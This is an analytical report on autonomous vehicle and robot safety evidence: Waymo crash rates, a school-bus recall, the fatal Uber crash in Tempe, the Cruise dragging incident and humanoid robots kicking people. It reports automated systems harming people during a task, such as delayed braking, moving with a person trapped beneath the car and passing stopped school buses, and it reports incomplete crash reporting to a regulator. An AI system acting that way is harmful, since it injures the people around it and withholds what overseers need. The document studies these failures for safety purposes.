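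A Waymo differs from a human-driven car in several ways at once. It has lasers and radar, has no driver who could be drunk, and keeps to the speed and distance its software sets. Comparing it with human drivers therefore cannot separate the effects of how its software organises goals and decisions from the effects of its sensors or the absence of drunk driving.

When two human drivers have a rear-end crash, one hits the other, so human drivers as a group hit and are hit equally often. Jang found that driverless cars hit the car in front about once for every eight times they were hit from behind. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate of hitting the car in front was 91 per cent lower than that of human drivers, though they calculated this from only two such crashes. These findings fit a machine that monitors the road continuously and keeps its distance, but an ordinary car with good automatic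 brakes might show much the same pattern.

Crashes from behind also depend on how other drivers respond. They make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes (88 of about 183), mainly because other kinds of crash have fallen further. Other drivers hit Waymos from behind no more often than they hit human-driven cars, and possibly less often, so the high share does not show that Waymo's cars brake in ways that people behind them do not expect.

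Assigning blame is harder than counting crashes because companies write the accounts of their own crashes. Jang used a language model to read these accounts and compared its answers with the recorded points of impact. In 26 crashes, the points of impact indicated that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model's answer matched in only seven. Human readers may be less swayed by the company's framing, but they rely on the same text.

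A company could measure the effect of one feature by giving it to a random half of its fleet. At Waymo's current rate of injury crashes, each group would need to drive about 70 million miles to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a feature that halved the rate. This is feasible for Waymo, which had driven 271 million miles in all by June 2026. Detecting a reduction of a fifth would take more than 500 million miles per group. None of these datasets includes such an experiment, and most robot makers have logged far too few miles to run one.

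### A traffic rule before and after an update

Violations involving school buses come closest to a test of a single feature. American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, a rule that designers of cognitive architectures would call a norm. Waymo's cars repeatedly broke this rule in Atlanta and Austin, and the company recalled its software in December 2025 to correct the problem.

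Chen (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* that NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether Waymo's recall had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026) adds that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said it had finished installing the new software. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

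The update did not eliminate the problem, but it may have reduced it. Suppose the cars had shared the roads with school buses for three months before the update and nine months after it, with twice as many cars in the fleet after the update. They would then have encountered about six times as many stopped buses after the update as before. Even if the update had prevented two thirds of the violations that would otherwise have followed it, two thirds of all violations would still have come after it. To judge the update, NHTSA needs the number of stopped buses the cars encountered in each period.

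In one of the later incidents, on 12 January 2026 in Austin, a Waymo stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) attributes this account to preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate. Six vehicles, including the Waymo, passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

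This is a real case of the off-switch game with a human who errs. Waiting behind a bus takes a minute or so, while passing it could kill a child. Under a safer rule, a remote assistant could keep the car stopped, but could send it past a possible stop signal only if the car's sensors or a second person confirmed that the signal was off.

### Partial automation and driver monitoring

Many more people own cars with partial automation, which steers and controls speed but needs a driver to watch the road at all times. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that these systems carry different risks, because supervising them is monotonous and tiring and many drivers trust the technology too much.

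Driver monitoring is a human-centred response to driver inattention. A camera or steering wheel sensor checks whether the driver is paying attention, and the car warns her or slows down if she is not. In 2024, IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems. It rated 11 poor, one acceptable and none good. The ratings measure design quality rather than crashes, including how the system checks the driver's eyes and hands and how quickly its warnings escalate.

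Other research by the institute in 2024 found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Its effect is hard to measure partly because owners choose when to switch it on, mostly on motorways, where crashes per mile are rare anyway. A maker who compares crash rates with the system on and off is also comparing different roads. Many of these cars also have automatic emergency braking, which does prevent crashes and can make the more expensive partial automation look useful.

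These findings also don't show how many injuries better monitoring would prevent. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger alerts for inattentive drivers, which could have provided a useful comparison. Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy because updated cars were still crashing. As with the school buses, crashes after an update show that a problem remains, but not how much the update reduced it. To measure that, researchers would need to know how many miles drivers covered with the system on before and after the update, and where they drove.

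### Tempe, 2018

Crash rates rarely show which decision led to an injury, but investigators with access to the machine's logs can sometimes find it. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own automated driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over when necessary. The NTSB's 2019 report reconstructs what the system did at each stage of its decision cycle.

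The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The system then changed its classification of her several times, between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. Each time, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore kept treating her as a newly detected object that might be standing still, even though several seconds of data showed her moving steadily across the road.

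The next failure was in how the software judged the pedestrian's intention. Its designers had built in a traffic rule as though it described how people behave, so the software expected pedestrians to cross only at crossings. She was not at one, so even if the software had classified her correctly, it might not have predicted that she would walk into the car's lane.

Uber's system detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had added a one-second delay before any emergency response because false alarms were making its cars brake hard. During that second, the system was supposed to check the hazard while the operator could intervene. The system began to slow the car and sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles an hour.

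At the start of the one-second delay, the car was about 22 metres from her and travelling at about 43 miles an hour (19 metres a second). By a rough calculation, braking immediately at 7 metres per second squared would have reduced its speed at impact to about 17 miles an hour. Many pedestrians survive being hit at that speed, and she would also have had slightly longer to get clear. Earlier recognition would have helped more, because braking at the same rate 3 seconds before impact would have stopped the car about 30 metres short of her.

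Uber's system relied on the operator in emergencies, and she had been looking at her phone. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Uber had earlier reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one, leaving one person to watch for rare failures in a machine that nearly always works, a task people do very poorly.

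Uber's setup disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the automated system was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with this braking on, and in most versions the car avoided the pedestrian. This is fairly direct evidence for including a simple safeguard that does not depend on the main system's reasoning, although it comes from a simulation by the company that made the safeguard.

Each failure also suggests a different repair. Engineers could keep an object's history when its classification changes, allow for pedestrians anywhere on the road, remove the delay or monitor the operator's eyes. Uber made all four kinds of change after the crash. A single investigation cannot show which change would prevent the most injuries, because it covers only one crash, in which all the failures occurred together.

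### San Francisco, 2023

In the case of Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, the most damaging decision came after the collision. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but struck her and stopped with her trapped underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres.

The pull-over was a planned safety response. A car that stops in the middle of a street after a minor collision can cause another one or block an ambulance, so moving to the kerb is often sensible. According to Cruise's recall notice, the software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. Its action selection then worked as designed, since pulling over was the programmed response to a side collision.

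The system had also lost track of the woman once she was under the car. A human driver who saw someone disappear beneath the bonnet would normally assume that she was still there. In cognitive architecture terms, she should have stayed in working memory until there was evidence that she was clear of the car, and a norm should have forbidden any movement until then. After a car hits a person, the safe state is to remain stationary, even if the car is in the way.

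This case also shows a weakness in crash rates. Because the car had already hit her, dragging her did not add a crash to the total. A company's cars could behave much worse after collisions without changing its crash rate, and the difference would appear only in how badly people were hurt.

Readable logs did not ensure that regulators quickly understood what had happened. Cruise had video of the dragging, but NHTSA later imposed a consent order on the company for failing to report the crash fully. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. Teoh and colleagues say that the Uber and Cruise crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programmes. They also caution that such events may not be representative. That is true of their frequency, but the design faults would have existed even if nobody had been hurt.

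### A child near a school

Uber's software did not account for pedestrians away from crossings. An open investigation into a Waymo crash concerns whether a car should slow down before a pedestrian is visible. On 23 January 2026, the Waymo hit a child who had run into the road near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. Land Line reports that, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings, the car was travelling at 17 mph when it braked, and the child had come out quickly from between two queued vehicles.

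Fox News' *Waymo under federal investigation after child struck* reports that the collision happened at drop-off time, with other children nearby, a crossing guard on duty and several double-parked vehicles. NHTSA is examining whether the car drove cautiously enough given these conditions.

Quick reactions cannot fully make up for speed here. Suppose a child appears 4 metres in front of a car that reacts in 0.3 seconds and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. From 10 miles an hour, the car stops in 2.8 metres. From 17 miles an hour, it needs 6.4 metres, so it hits the child at about 13 miles an hour. To avoid her, the car would have to slow down before it could detect her, because of the school, the parked vehicles and the time of day. Slowing for those reasons is an example of semantic safety in traffic, and it would be a fair test of whether a model's understanding of a scene prevents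 injuries. The investigators have not yet said whether a slower approach would have avoided this collision.

### Humanoids at shows and in shops

Most of the humanoid robot incidents of 2026 are known mainly from short videos. On 1 June, a Unitree G1 performing a kung-fu routine at a botanical garden in Urumqi, China, kicked a boy in the stomach. *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu* (Kowal, 2026) reports the organisers' statement that the boy was not seriously hurt and did not need hospital treatment. Kowal believes that the robot was following a preset sequence and that the boy had come within its reach. Infobae reports that in an earlier case a G1 turned towards the front row during a dance and hit a child in the face.

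If the routine in Urumqi was preset, the robot was not choosing its actions, so the incident with the boy was not the result of a bad decision by a cognitive architecture. The obvious remedy would be a barrier beyond the reach of the robot's longest kick, or a sensor that stops the show when someone crosses a line. A G1 weighs about 35 kilograms, and a child's head or stomach may be level with its moving limbs.

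In September, videos showed a humanoid kicking an engineer who was operating it at a demonstration in China. Khaama Press reports that he avoided the first kick and that the second knocked the remote control from his hands, while Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026) describes a hit followed by a second kick that he avoided. Both say he was not injured. Khaama Press adds that neither the authorities nor the developers had announced a cause.

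Whatever made the robot kick, the incident shows a design problem. The engineer regained control only after he had picked up the remote, and someone who needs a remote to control a robot should not have to stand within the robot's reach. A second stop button held by someone further away would be a cheap precaution.

In the third case, a customer at an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia, pushed a humanoid robot called Syoma. It moved towards him with what looked like kicks until staff restrained it. Adevărul points out that the movements, which many viewers took for anger, could have come from the robot's programming, from sensors responding to the push or from a person controlling it remotely. A robot trying to recover its balance might also take quick steps towards someone, though nothing in the reports establishes that this happened.

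Infobae attributes most incidents of this kind to software or calibration faults, but neither it nor the other reports cite official findings for the humanoid cases. To find a cause, an investigator would need the robot's command log, control mode at the time, sensor readings and a record of who could operate it. Without these, a faulty sensor, a badly placed audience or a person with a second remote could each explain the same video, and each would need a different fix.

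The videos cannot show how often such incidents happen either, because millions of people watch a kick online but nobody sees an uneventful shift in a shop. No one has published the number of hours that humanoids spend among the public. If organisers had to report those hours and every unplanned contact, including harmless ones, they could begin to compare contact rates between robots.
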